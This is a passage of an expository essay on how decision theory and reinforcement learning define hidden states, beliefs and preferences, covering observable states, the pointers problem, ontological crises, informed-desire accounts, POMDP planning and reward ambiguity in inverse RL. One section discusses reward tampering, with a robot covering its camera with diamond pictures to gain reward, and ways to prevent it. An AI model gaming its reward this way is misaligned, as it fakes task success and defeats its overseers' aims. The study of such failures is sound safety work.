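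The economist Edi Karni is closer to the history theorists. In *States of nature and the nature of states*, Karni (2017) argues that states must be observable, and builds them from actions and their perceivable consequences. Each state assigns a consequence to every action. Under this definition, throwing the egg away in the omelette example has only one consequence, a five-egg omelette, because nobody perceives the waste of a good egg. Likewise, a patient's state of health is only the results of tests and the response to treatments. Karni acknowledges that even these states are not fully observable. A patient who has surgery at one hospital, for example, never learns how it would have gone at another.

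The number of such states also grows quickly. Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *Subjective Distributions*, consider a choice between urns that contain balls of unknown colours. With three urns and four colours there are 4³ = 64 states and 63 probabilities to assess, but calculating expected utility requires only nine, three for each urn. Karni's earlier paper, *Subjective Expected Utility Theory without States of the World* (2005), uses no states. Each action has its own probabilities over effects, and utility depends on the effect and the person's wealth.

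| Theory | What the person ranks | What she needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Savage | Acts | Every relevant state, and what each act would lead to in it |
| Jeffrey | Propositions | How probable each proposition is, including those about her own acts |
| Karni, observable states | Actions, and bets on their results | Which perceivable consequences each action could have |
| Karni, no states | Actions and bets | How likely each effect is under each action |
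| Bowling and colleagues | Distributions over histories | What she could observe and do, but not what lies behind it |

### Good appearances and good facts

Critics object that an expert who values only observations should be as happy with a convincing fake as with the real thing. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, a 2019 paper, examines this problem in machines. In its example, a robot earns reward for each diamond it sees in a goal area, and it can tape small pictures of diamonds to its camera lens. If the reward depends on the latest image, the robot earns the most by covering the lens with pictures.

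The history theorists' best reply is that the history includes the taping, so a reward that depends on the whole history can exclude diamonds that appear after the robot has touched its lens. The paper shows that a suitable reward always exists if some fixed policy reliably does the task, because the reward can be limited to times when the robot is following that policy. This proof has little practical value, since anyone who knew the policy could program it directly.

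A more useful version of this view makes preferences depend on history through the agent's beliefs. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, studied agents whose utility depends on their interaction history, and the 2019 paper credits Hibbard with proposing to base reward on what the agent believes about the world. Suppose the tiger listener could put on headphones that always play a growl from the left. Three growls would normally make her 99.5% sure that the tiger is on the left. But her history records that she put the headphones on, so her belief stays at 0.5 and the expected reward for opening the right-hand door is still −45. She therefore has no reason to fool herself if her reward has the form E[R(s, a) | h].

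This answers the crude form of the objection, provided that the history carries enough information about the facts that matter. It also makes the history view depend on what it was meant to remove. To know that the growls in the headphones should not count, one needs a model of how sounds relate to tigers, and the rewards have to change whenever that model does. The 2019 paper describes an extreme case in which retraining reverses the order in which a machine stores its beliefs, so that (0.9, 0.1) now means what (0.1, 0.9) used to mean. A reward function based on those numbers would then encourage the opposite behaviour, although nothing in the world had changed. A history theorist can recalculate the rewards each time, but the old table of histories lacks the information needed to do so. In the listener's case, the missing information is that meeting the tiger has a reward of −100 and finding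 the prize has a reward of 10.

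## The view that people value things they never observe

The tiger listener eventually opens a door and finds out where the tiger was. But people never learn the truth about much of what they care about. A woman whose brother disappeared ten years ago may hope that he is living happily somewhere, and she may die without finding out. On this view, her hope is about her brother, not about anything she will observe. Rewards therefore depend on hidden states, but these are states in her own picture of the world, which may be wrong.

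### The pointers problem

Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, argued for this view while asking how an AI system could learn what people want. The argument treats a person as an ideal Bayesian. She has a model of the world, made of variables linked by cause and effect, and she takes the action with the highest expected utility. Its premises are:

1. Her utility depends on the state of the whole world, including the happiness of people she will never meet.
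2. Most variables in her model are latent. Her eyes receive only light, from which she infers trees, cars and other people.
3. Her observations do not settle what these variables are, however well she reasons. A happy smile and a fixed grin can look the same.
4. She cares about the true values of the variables and not about her estimates. She wants other people to be happy, not just to look happy to her.
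5. She cares about large-scale things such as people and trees, not about molecules. People had values long before anyone had heard of quantum fields.
6. Some of the things she cares about may not exist.

In Wentworth's view, a person can value the happiness of someone she has never thought about. Her model of the world is like a computer program that stores a rule for generating an infinite list and works out only the entries it needs. She also never has to calculate her total utility, because she can make a choice by working out only what it would change.

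People care about how things really are, but the things they care about are defined inside their models of the world. Someone may want ghosts to be happy, not just to believe that they are. If there are no ghosts, no fact settles whether the wish has come true. Wentworth uses the term "pointers problem" for the problem of saying what, if anything, a person's latent variables correspond to in the world or in someone else's model. Some of these variables clearly correspond to something. For example, examining one tree tells you about other trees, so even an alien with a very different model would have reason to notice the pattern.

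Someone trying to help her may predict badly if they use her model, but a better model may lack the variables her utility depends on.

### Same choices, different values

Suppose Vera and Walt can each pay for one patient's treatment at one of two clinics. The North clinic cures 80% of its patients and the South clinic 50%, and neither tells donors whether the patient was cured. Vera values a cure at 10 and a failure at 0, so paying North is worth 8 to her and paying South is worth 5. Walt does not care whether the patient recovers, but he likes supporting clinics with good records, and he also values paying North at 8 and South at 5. Keeping the money is worth 6 to each of them.

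Vera and Walt will both pay North, and both would keep their money if North closed. Under softmax choice, they would also make the same mistakes equally often. But the treatment at North fails one time in five, and when it does, Vera gets nothing she wanted, while Walt loses nothing.

The general reason, which Wentworth gives in the discussion below the essay, is that replacing hidden rewards with their averages given the history leaves every choice unchanged. History theorists make the same point, but Wentworth draws a different conclusion from it, that behaviour cannot show whether a person values the hidden facts. Vera and Walt would behave differently only if the link between records and cures changed. For example, if North began to admit only patients who would have recovered anyway, Vera would stop paying but Walt would continue.

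Choices are also silent about anything the chooser cannot affect. Suppose Vera gives weight w to the happiness H of people in a country she will never influence, and let x be everything else she values. If u is her total utility, then for any action a,

E[u | a] = E[x | a] + w E[H]

The last term is the same for every action, so it cancels out of every comparison, and her choices would be the same whether w were 0 or 1,000.

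A critic might say that a value which never affects a choice is not a value, and that people care only about how things will seem to them. We could test the second claim by offering Vera a choice between a recovery that she will later believe was a failure and a failure that she will later believe was a recovery, knowing that she will forget having chosen. If she picks the real recovery, she cares about more than her own future beliefs. But her choice wouldn't prove that she values the recovery itself, because someone like Walt might pick it because he values making that choice.

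### When the model is replaced

People also change their models. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, describes an agent that has learned classical physics and wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. It then adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all. Its goal no longer has a definite meaning, and it cannot plan until it redefines the goal. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the set of things that exist according to a model. *Model-based Utility Functions* gives the example of an agent whose utility is 1 when John Smith is healthy. The agent must find both John Smith and his health in a model it has learned for itself, and the description may match nothing in that model.

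An agent could avoid the crisis by valuing only its sensory inputs, since the possible inputs stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc rejects this because the agent's designers care about its effects on the world, for which any signal is only a proxy. He proposes translating the utility function instead:

1. A function φ matches each state of the new model with a probability distribution over states of the old one.
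2. The utility of a new state is the average utility of the old states that φ matches it with.
3. A second function translates from the old model to the new one.
4. A computer adjusts both functions until each model can stand in for the other. Translating a new state into the old model, predicting the effect of an action there and translating back should give almost the same answer as the new model gives directly. The models' predictions about observations should match too.

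In his test, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see when it is at either end, but the squares in between look alike. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. The best translation from ten runs matched each end with the same end of the old corridor, the second square with the old second, and the fourth with the old third. It split the middle square almost evenly between the old second and third. The right-hand end therefore keeps its utility of 1 and every other square has 0, as most people would expect.

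The example is easy because the agent can see the thing it values. If it had valued the old second square, the same translation would give a utility of 1 to the new second square and 0.503 to the middle one, and it is hard to say whether that would be right. De Blanc observes that translating to the other model and back nearly recovers the original state. This is true at the ends, but an agent that started in the middle square would return to it with a probability of only 0.276, less than for either neighbour. He admits that the method is ad hoc, covers only certain models and takes too much computation for large ones.

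Wentworth and Lorell (2025) worked out when a translation is guaranteed to exist in *Natural Latents*. Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two sets of observations, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different latent variables. X₁ and X₂ must be independent once the value of either person's latent variable is known. Alice can then be sure that her variable is a function of Bob's, whatever his is, if and only if hers can be worked out from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone.

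The "only if" half has a short proof. Bob may use X₁ itself as his latent variable, because X₁ and X₂ are independent given X₁. Alice's variable must therefore be a function of X₁ and, by the same argument, of X₂. Wentworth and Lorell also prove a version for conditions that hold only approximately.

Temperature meets both conditions in a gas at equilibrium. You can determine the temperature from any large part of the gas, and once you know it, the details of one part give you no further information about another. De Blanc's agent could therefore probably keep its goal even after its model of the world no longer included atoms. The tiger's location comes very close to meeting both conditions if X₁ and X₂ each contain a hundred sounds, but not if each is a single sound.

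The theorem covers only variables that the observations determine, so it helps least where the pointers problem is hardest. For example, the observations may not reveal what a stranger with a fixed smile is feeling. The theorem also requires Alice and Bob to expect the same observations, and they may not if only one of them believes in ghosts.

### Whose beliefs a helper should use

Abram Demski, the AI alignment researcher from whom Wentworth took the name "pointers", replied in the discussion of *The Pointers Problem* that nobody should impose a translation from outside. An ideal Bayesian would want a helper to maximise her utility using her own prior (her beliefs before seeing any evidence). A helper convinced that the moon is made of blue cheese would make plans she had good reason to distrust, even if it had a perfect copy of her utility function. If she does trust how the helper forms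 its beliefs, her own prior would lead her to accept them, so the helper loses nothing by using her prior.

Real people's beliefs are often bad, and Demski does not suggest copying them. The helper should use the prior that people would endorse on reflection, including their considered view of what to do when something they value turns out not to exist. The discussion gives the example of people who justify almost everything they do by the happiness of their dead ancestors. If they learned that no ancestors were around to be happy, they might:

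- give up the values that depended on ancestors
- keep the same values for other reasons
- keep them with a more abstract idea of pleasing one's ancestors
- keep most of them but revise those that ancestor worship had distorted

On Demski's view, the helper should learn which of these responses the people themselves would endorse.

Wentworth partly agreed, but expected a general method of translation to work in most cases and to report an error in the remaining cases, such as ghosts. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of learning agents, accepted that the helper should use the person's prior but pointed out a puzzle. An observer can infer the person's prior and utility only if the person already acts almost as well as that prior allows, so it is unclear how a helper with the same prior and utility could do better. Kosoy answered that the helper can observe and do different things,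 including using a powerful computer.

Another participant denied that ghosts cause a crisis, since someone who doesn't believe in ghosts can still want them to be happy if they exist. That seems right, but it is less convincing for the ancestor worshippers, whose reasons for almost everything else depend on believing that ghosts exist.

Another objection was that people can simply tell an advanced AI what they value, because it will understand what they mean by ordinary words. Today's language models make this more persuasive than in 2020. But a system could predict exactly how Vera uses the word "cured" without meaning the same thing by it, and a system that understood her might still pursue something else.

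Demski's proposal also depends on what it means to endorse something on reflection, which philosophers have been trying to define for much longer.

### What a fully informed person would want

Full-information accounts hold that what is good for a person depends on what she would want if she knew all the relevant facts. They respond to a problem with the simpler theory that whatever she wants is good for her. In an example from Sobel (2009), *Subjectivism and Idealization*, a woman longs to marry her high-school sweetheart without knowing that they are incompatible. Sobel traces the full-information idea to John Stuart Mill, who deferred to people acquainted with both options, and to Henry Sidgwick, who asked for "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual".

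Peter Railton proposed an influential version in 1986. As quoted in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer 2011), it defines a person's good as what he would want himself to want if he were "fully and vividly informed about himself and his circumstances" and reasoned without error. In a passage quoted in *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007), Railton calls the actual person A and his informed self A+. A's good depends on what A+ would want A to seek in A's position, not on what A+ wants for himself. In one of Shemmer's examples, the informed self has learned to appreciate fine wine but does not want the actual self to pay for bottles he would not enjoy.

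Zhuang's *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* (2025) recounts Railton's example of Lonnie, who feels ill and wants milk. A fully informed Lonnie would know that clear liquids would help, and would want his actual self to want those instead. An observer who takes Lonnie's choice at face value learns only what he wants while misinformed. Railton's account can also cover things a person will never observe, because the fully informed version of that person knows about them. Demski would have a helper start from the person's own prior and learn from evidence, whereas Railton replaces the person's beliefs with the truth.

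The philosopher David Enoch asks why informed desires should count for more than actual ones. It makes sense to correct a watch because the time does not depend on what the watch shows. If the watch's reading determined the time, there would be nothing to correct. Likewise, if desires make things good, it is unclear why anyone should correct them. Sobel answers that a desire based on a false picture of something is not really a desire for that thing as it is.

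### One adviser for every life

Sobel defended the reason for idealising desires, but he had earlier attacked the idea of full information itself, calling the approach "unworkable" in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994). One of his examples is a forecast of all the first kisses a person might have. After several of them, she can no longer experience another as someone who has never kissed anybody. *Against utilitarianism*, an online outline of the argument, distinguishes two ways in which the informed self might sample different lives. If she lives them one after another and remembers them, the earlier ones affect how she experiences the later ones. If she forgets each life before starting the next, she may reach conflicting verdicts at different times and then need a further rule for combining them.

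Connie Rosati made a related objection in 1995, which Norlin (1995) explains in a review. Suppose someone must choose between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness. Fully appreciating either life takes a certain kind of character. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to be so changeable that she had no character of her own on which to base a preference. Rosati also argues that a person without empathy may not care what an empathetic version of herself would advise.

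Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that such an adviser is hard to imagine, not that one is impossible, and suggests limiting the information to what the person is capable of knowing. *Against utilitarianism* points out that Sobel's argument requires the adviser never to make a mistake, a standard no one applies to other ways of judging. Shemmer thinks the objection succeeds against the usual form of the account and adds another. The adviser needs some standard for turning her own wants into advice for someone else. Telling her to be benevolent would be circular, because benevolence means promoting the other person's good, which the account is supposed to define. Sobel still considered informed-desire accounts the most plausible theory of well-being in 2009.

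These objections are strongest when someone has to compare whole lives. To advise Vera, A+ only needs to know which clinic's patient would recover, and knowing that doesn't require living two lives. The difficulty returns when the hidden fact is itself an experience, such as what the patient feels.

A more practical problem is that the account defines a person's good without giving an observer a way to find out what it is. Zhuang imagines David, who is miserable in a foreign country and wants to turn on the radio, unaware that there is a music festival near his apartment. An observer with a full description of the festival still could not tell whether an informed David would want to go, unless the observer already knew how much David would value the music.

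There may also be no single answer to what the ancestor worshippers would value without their ancestors. *On the limits of idealized values* argues that a person can give authority to many processes and imagined advisers, and that idealisation does not make any one of them the correct standard. At some point she has to choose who to be instead of trying to discover who she would become. If so, a helper cannot simply find the answer, because it partly depends on a decision the worshippers have not yet made.

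## Whether the true state can ever be known

Railton's fully informed adviser knows the true state by definition. Whether an ordinary expert can know it depends on what "know" means. It could mean being certain of the state, giving it a high probability, knowing enough about it to act well, or knowing only what the possible states are. After two sounds from the left, the tiger listener is only 97% sure where the tiger is, but she knows enough to open the right-hand door. She could work this out only because she already knew that the tiger must be behind one of the two doors.

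Experts usually do not know the true state with certainty, but an MDP can still predict an expert's choices well if she knows enough about the state to act well.

### A tiger that moves

An observer can become nearly certain of the true state when noise is the only obstacle. If the tiger stays put and each sound is right 85% of the time, a typical run of 20 has 17 right sounds and 3 wrong ones. After such a run, the chance that the tiger is not on the side most of the sounds indicated is about 3 in 100 billion. The listener's belief in the true location approaches 1 as she keeps listening but never reaches it, because any finite run of sounds could occur with the tiger on either side.

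Now suppose that the tiger changes rooms with probability 0.05 between one sound and the next. If p is the listener's belief that it is on the left, she must allow for a move before she hears anything new:

q = 0.95p + 0.05(1 − p) = 0.05 + 0.9p

Zhang, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *From Likelihood Convergence to Parameter Convergence in POMDPs*, call q the predictive belief. A sound from the left then turns it into the posterior belief

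p′ = 0.85q ÷ (0.85q + 0.15(1 − q))

| Sounds heard, all from the left | Belief if the tiger stays put | Belief if it may move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.850 | 0.850 |
| 2 | 0.970 | 0.961 |
| 3 | 0.995 | 0.984 |
| 4 | 0.9990 | 0.988 |
| 5 | 0.9998 | 0.989 |
| No limit | 1 | 0.989 |

The ceiling is the belief at which p′ equals p. This gives 0.63p² − 0.58p − 0.0425 = 0, whose positive solution is 0.989. From there, the possible move lowers her belief to 0.940, and the next sound from the left returns it to 0.989. Listening for longer doesn't raise it further, because old sounds go out of date as fast as new ones arrive. A single sound from the right would lower it to 0.734.

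The order of the sounds now matters too. If she hears one from the left and then one from the right, her belief is 0.437 rather than 0.5, so she can no longer work out her belief by counting the sounds from each side. She will never be synchronised with the process in the sense used in *Divergent Predictive States* (Jurgens and Crutchfield, 2021), which requires an observer to know the hidden state for certain.

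She can still act well, since she can expect 8.8 if she opens the right-hand door immediately after a long run of sounds from the left, compared with 10 for someone who sees the tiger. But if the tiger changed rooms 40% of the time, she could never be more than 88.5% sure where it was. Opening a door would then be worth −2.6 at best, compared with −1 for listening, so she should never open one. The sounds are equally reliable in both cases, so whether she knows enough to open a door depends on how fast the state changes and on what is at stake.

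Someone who reads the record afterwards can know more about where the tiger was than the listener did, because later sounds are also evidence about its earlier position. If the tiger moves 5% of the time, a later reader can be 99.93% sure that it was on the left in the middle of a long run of left sounds. The listener could have been at most 98.9% sure at the time, and that lower figure explains her choice.

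### Two machines and one coin

The listener at least knows what the possible states are. Sometimes the observations do not settle even that.

Suppose a coin lies in a glass box on top of a hidden machine, and someone looks at it once a minute. Between looks, the coin changes face 20% of the time, regardless of its earlier changes. One engineer believes the machine turns the coin over with probability 0.2 each minute. Another believes it tosses the coin with probability 0.4 and otherwise leaves it alone. A toss changes the face half the time, so the second machine would also change it 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% of the time.

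The turning machine can be written as a hidden Markov model with two states, heads and tails. The model for the tossing machine has four, because its state also includes whether the machine has just tossed the coin. Any given sequence of heads and tails has the same probability under both models. Under the second model, if the coin shows heads twice in a row, there is a 25% chance that the machine tossed it in between, and no later observation will change that probability.

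Different models can produce identical records, and Zhang and colleagues work out when data will recover the right one. Even in the best case, the data recover the model only up to a relabelling of the states, such as swapping "good" and "bad" throughout the bus model. For models with no more states than possible observations, their theorem requires different beliefs about the state to imply different predictions about the next observation, a condition known as "weakly revealing". It also requires that each action keep different beliefs distinct, and that the data cover all the states and actions. Their results extend to some models with more states than observations, but no theorem could make the tossing machine recoverable, because "heads after a toss" and "heads left alone" look the same and have the same future.

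The simpler model doesn't necessarily have the true state. If there is a machine under the box, either it tossed the coin or it didn't, and someone could look inside and find out. They could also swap the coin for one weighted to land on heads, which would affect the results of a machine that tosses the coin but not one that turns it. The two models are equivalent only for a particular set of observations and actions. Someone who had bet that the coin would not be tossed would care whether it was, even if she never found out.

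### States defined by what they predict

Computational mechanics, a theory that the physicist James Crutchfield and others have developed since 1989, offers a definition of the state that does not require opening the box. Two histories count as equivalent if they give every possible future the same probability:

Pr(future | h) = Pr(future | h′)

A causal state is a set of histories that all give the same probabilities for the future. Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, proved that causal states predict as well as the entire past does. Once the causal state is known, the past and the future are independent, so the causal states form a Markov process. Any other summary that predicts equally well must draw all the same distinctions and perhaps some unnecessary ones, so the causal states are the unique summary that predicts this well with the least memory.

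The coin has two causal states, one for each face. *Robust inference of memory structure for efficient quantum modelling of stochastic processes* (2019) discusses a similar coin and notes that causal states can merge for special values of the probabilities. If the coin changed face half the time, for instance, its present face would not help predict later faces, so there would be only one causal state. In the original example, the causal states match those of the turning machine, but this is no evidence that the machine turns the coin, because the definition of causal states ignores a distinction that makes no difference to prediction.

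When the tiger moves, there are infinitely many causal states even though there are only two rooms, because every different belief implies different odds for the next sound. Jurgens and Crutchfield explain that this is normal for hidden Markov processes. In one of their examples, two hidden states give rise to beliefs that form a Cantor set, the set of points left after removing the middle of an interval, then the middle of each remaining piece, and so on for ever. According to *Taxonomy of Prediction* (2025), the set of causal states can be finite, fractal or continuous. The simplest account of what produces the sounds (a tiger and two rooms) is therefore far smaller than the simplest device for predicting them. The uniqueness theorem applies only to predictors, so it doesn't establish which mechanism produces the sounds.

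Causal states also depend on what someone chooses to measure. In *What Is a Macrostate?*, Shalizi and Moore discuss this for large-scale physical quantities such as temperature and pressure. They reject some physicists' view that these quantities reflect our ignorance about molecules, because ice would then melt when somebody became ignorant enough about it. They argue that people choose which variables to observe, but whether those variables predict their own future is a fact about the world. When they don't, scientists look for further variables and build instruments to measure them, until the description is Markov. For any starting set of observations, there is a unique coarsest description at which this search can stop.

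This is a good account of what one needs to know to predict, but it is less useful for working out what would happen if someone intervened. *Causal blankets* (2020) warns that causal states are guaranteed to support conclusions about interventions only when the system is fully observed, and the weighted coin shows why. Causal states also don't settle what an expert's preferences are about, because, like predictive state representations, they can merge the loaded robot and the empty one into one state.

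### A world bigger than the agent

Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton proposed the "big world hypothesis" in 2024, which *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) quotes as the claim that in many decision problems the agent is "orders of magnitude smaller than the environment". In Sequoia Capital's interview *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton argues that this is obvious because the world contains many other agents. For example, an investor's thoughts matter to someone asking for money, but that person cannot hold a copy of the investor's mind. Bigger computers do not solve the problem, because everyone else gets them too, which makes the world more complicated.

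An agent with n bits of memory has at most 2ⁿ internal states, so if the world has more states than that, the agent cannot tell them all apart. *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics* (2026) adds limits on how fast an agent can compute and how much information can reach it, and treats all three limits as consequences of physics. The standard theory leaves such limits out. Kaelbling and colleagues acknowledge that their early survey assumes, for discrete problems, that one can list every state and store the list in memory.

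An agent that is part of the world faces a further difficulty. A complete model of the world would have to include a complete model of the agent, which would be as big as the agent itself. *Embedded Agency* (2019) concludes that the real world may not be among the possibilities the agent considers. If it is not, Bayes' rule cannot lead the agent to the true state, because a hypothesis that starts with zero probability never gains any.

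Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) made this precise in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*. Their world can run any computer program and follows the same local rule everywhere. One example is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours. The agent is a finite patch of such a world that receives inputs and produces outputs at its edge. They prove that, however large the patch is, the agent faces a POMDP with infinitely many states and cannot produce every pattern of behaviour.

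They also prove that an agent does worse if it ever stops learning. In *The Need for a Big World Simulator*, Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues (2024) wanted a formal model of a small agent in a big world to have this feature, among others. But the result assumes an agent whose unusual goal is to behave in ways that are as complex as possible while remaining predictable from its own past, so it does not apply directly to a commuter who wants to stay dry. She will never know the full state of the world but only needs to know whether it is raining, which is the same observation that Savage's small worlds are based on.

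Some researchers expect capable agents to get much closer to the truth. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* contrasts the big world hypothesis with the "platonic representation hypothesis" of Huh and colleagues (2024), which holds that AI models become more alike as they grow and take on more tasks, because fewer functions can perform all the tasks. If that is right, the models may be converging on whatever generates the data. A theorem in *General agents contain world models* (2025) also suggests this. If an agent competently pursues enough different goals, anyone who can question it about them can reconstruct an approximate model of its environment from its choices. The proof covered only environments that the agent sees completely. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it to hidden states and to agents that act partly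 at random, although the reconstruction is less accurate for random agents.

These theorems concern how the world works, not what state it is in now. The tiger listener could have a perfect model of tigers, doors and sounds and still not know which door to open. According to the 2025 paper, a model implicit in an agent's choices also shows little about what the agent knows. An agent can be competent at a wide range of goals in a small world yet unable to grasp the big one. Sequoia's interviewer made a similar point to Javed, that some self-driving cars learn mainly in simulators and then drive on real roads. Javed replied that this works because engineers correct the simulator whenever it fails to match the roads.

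### States in plain view

In some problems the expert can see the state. Both players in a chess game see the board. The board position alone is not quite a Markov state, because the rules on castling and repeated positions depend on earlier moves, but the players know those moves too. The state is therefore visible as long as the model leaves out the opponent's mind. A player who is trying to exploit how a particular opponent thinks faces a hidden state, because they can't see what the opponent is planning.

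In other problems the state is hidden, but each observation is enough to identify it. For example, a robot's camera may never take the same picture twice, but each picture could have come from only one room. Researchers call such a problem a Block MDP, and they call a rule that turns observations into states a decoder. For an expert who already has the right decoder, getting an observation is as good as seeing the state.

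Even when a decoder exists, it can be hard to learn. When the learner sees the states directly and there are finitely many of them, Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, reports that the number of attempts needed to find a nearly optimal policy grows in proportion to the number of states, the number of actions and the cube of the number of steps, apart from logarithmic factors. *The Sample Complexity of Policy Learning with Mu-Resets* (2026) constructs a Block MDP with four hidden states at each step, in which a learner cannot find the best policy efficiently. The observations almost never repeat, and there are so many possible decoders that the learner cannot work out which is right, even if it can restart from states all along the route. A novice looking at X-rays is in a similar position if the film settles the diagnosis but she can't yet read it. An observer who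 models her with an MDP because the film contains the information wrongly assumes she has the decoder.

### How much an unreliable clue is worth

Most problems are somewhere between chess and pure guesswork, and theorists have tried to determine how good the observations must be for planning to be feasible. Without such a condition, finding the best policy in a POMDP is PSPACE-hard, as Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 (recounted in Dobson, Jog and Shiu, 2026, *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs*). This means it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. The result holds even if the observations contain no noise and only fail to distinguish some states. Later results showed that it is also hard to find an approximately best policy, or the best policy that uses only the latest observation.

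These are worst cases, and the hard problems may look nothing like the ones that people face. In 2022 Noah Golowich and colleagues showed that planning gets much easier when the observations satisfy a condition called observability. If p and q are two beliefs about the state, and Kp and Kq are the predictions they give for the next observation, then the condition is

‖Kp − Kq‖₁ ≥ γ ‖p − q‖₁

where ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute differences and γ is now a measure of how informative the observations are, not a discount factor. In the tiger problem γ is 0.7. If the sounds were right only half the time, it would be 0.

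Dobson and colleagues replace observability with a weaker condition, decodability. An observation is ρ-decodable if some rule for guessing the state from it is right with probability at least ρ, whatever the state is. In the tiger problem, guessing that the tiger is where the sound came from gives a ρ of 0.85. Another example is a robot in a hotel with 100 rooms in 50 identical pairs. Observability fails because the robot can't tell a room from its twin in a single look, but it can guess right half the time, so ρ is 0.5. Blind guessing among S states gives a ρ of 1/S, so the condition is informative only when there are many states and ρ is well above 1/S.

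A clue can be very useful even when it is usually wrong. Suppose each guess has only a ρ = 0.1 chance of being right. The chance that 44 guesses in a row are wrong is about 1%, so there is about a 99% chance that at least one of the last 44 was right. If the planner could identify the last correct guess, it could discard everything earlier and work forward from there. It can't, so it keeps a probability for each possible time of that guess, along with the recent actions and observations. This summary is small enough to plan with, and the resulting policy can come arbitrarily close to the best one.

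This takes quasipolynomial time, which grows roughly like K raised to a multiple of log K, where K is the number of states, actions, observations or steps, whichever is largest.

| Rate of growth | Typical of | Size when K is 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| K⁴ | Planning when the state is visible | 10¹² |
| K to the power log₂ K | Planning with decodable observations | About 10³⁰ |
| 2 to the power K | Planning with no such condition | About 10³⁰¹ |

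Golowich and colleagues showed that no algorithm can do much better, assuming a standard conjecture about the difficulty of logic puzzles (the exponential time hypothesis). Their proof carries over to decodable problems. Decodability has the practical advantage that a computer can check it quickly, whereas finding the exact γ for observability is a hard problem.

An expert who never sees the state may still be able to choose almost as well as her information allows, but the general method for doing so takes far more calculation than planning with a visible state. Anyone who models her as acting perfectly on her beliefs is relying on her problem having a shortcut, as the original tiger problem does.

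Seeing the state after the event also helps. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) reviews problems in which the last L steps determine the state, as four frames do in most Atari games. A learner who never sees the hidden state may need a number of attempts that grows like Aᴸ, where A is the number of actions. With four actions and ten steps, that is about a million. A learner who sees the state during training can avoid this by copying an expert who always sees it. Zurcher may have been in a somewhat similar position, since his company rebuilt its own engines. But copying such an expert fails in problems where the learner has to seek out the state. Someone who can see the tiger never stops to listen, so a learner who copied her would never learn that listening is worthwhile.

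## Whether choices can reveal preferences and beliefs separately

An observer cannot separate what the expert wants from what she believes using her choices alone. Every method proposed for doing so adds an assumption, such as that the reward is known or that the expert holds a particular belief. Many rewards fit the same behaviour even when the expert sees the state and knows exactly how the world works, so not knowing her beliefs is only part of the difficulty.

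### Rewards that fit equally well

Suppose a walker comes to a junction. The left road leads to a café, where a coffee is worth 5 to her, and the right road leads to a park, which is worth 3. She turns left. An observer could explain her choice just as well by saying that she gets 5 from turning left and nothing from the coffee.

This is an example of reward shaping, which moves reward from one point in a plan to another. Rawat and Rust give the general formula. Take any function h that assigns a number to each state, and replace the reward R with

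Rₕ(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) h(s′) − h(s)

where the sum runs over next states. The expert receives h in advance when she heads for a state and gives it back when she acts there. Over a whole path the additions cancel, except for −h in the starting state, which she cannot change. The value of every action in state s therefore falls by the same amount, h(s), and neither the best action nor the softmax probabilities change. For the walker, h is 5 at the café and 0 elsewhere, if we ignore discounting.

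Suppose roadworks swap the roads, so that the left one leads to the park. A walker who wants coffee will now turn right. The shaped reward still gives 5 for turning left, plus 3 for the park, so it predicts that she will turn left. It was correct only for the old map because its formula contains the old transition probabilities. If a toll were added to either road instead, the shaped reward would still predict her response correctly, because a toll changes the rewards but not the map.

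Rawat and Rust also mention an extreme case, in which the reward for each action is the logarithm of how often the expert takes it. This reward fits any behaviour perfectly. It also makes every state equally valuable, so it predicts that the expert will behave the same way however the world changes.

In an experiment by Justin Fu and colleagues, which Rawat and Rust recount, a simulated four-legged "ant" lost two legs. It learned to crawl with a method that estimated the reward and h separately, but failed completely with a reward that had absorbed the original conditions. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, warns that this separation is guaranteed only under strict conditions, including that the reward depends only on the state and that the effects of actions are certain.

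Rawat and Rust explain the ambiguity by counting knowns and unknowns. With S states and A actions, the observer knows S(A − 1) independent choice probabilities, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1. The discount factor, rewards and transition probabilities contain 1 + S(A − 1) + S²A unknowns. With 10 states and three actions, there are 321 unknowns and 20 known probabilities. The count is rough because it leaves out one reward per state and includes transition probabilities that can be calculated from the others, but an exact count still gives 301 unknowns.

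If the observer already knows the discount factor and the transition probabilities, only the 30 rewards are unknown. The choices still provide ten too few numbers to determine them, one for each state, matching the freedom in h exactly. Kang restates a theorem by Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar that two rewards lead to the same softmax choices if and only if they differ by shaping. More data does not remove this ambiguity. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the squared error in a learned reward can shrink in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations, but their measure gives no weight to errors that leave behaviour unchanged.

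Economists usually supply the missing information by assuming a fixed reward for one action in every state. Kang calls this "a normalization, not a restriction", while Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous". Both descriptions are fair, because a wrong assumption about that reward does no harm while the transition probabilities stay the same but can make predictions wrong once they change.

### Two listeners who choose alike

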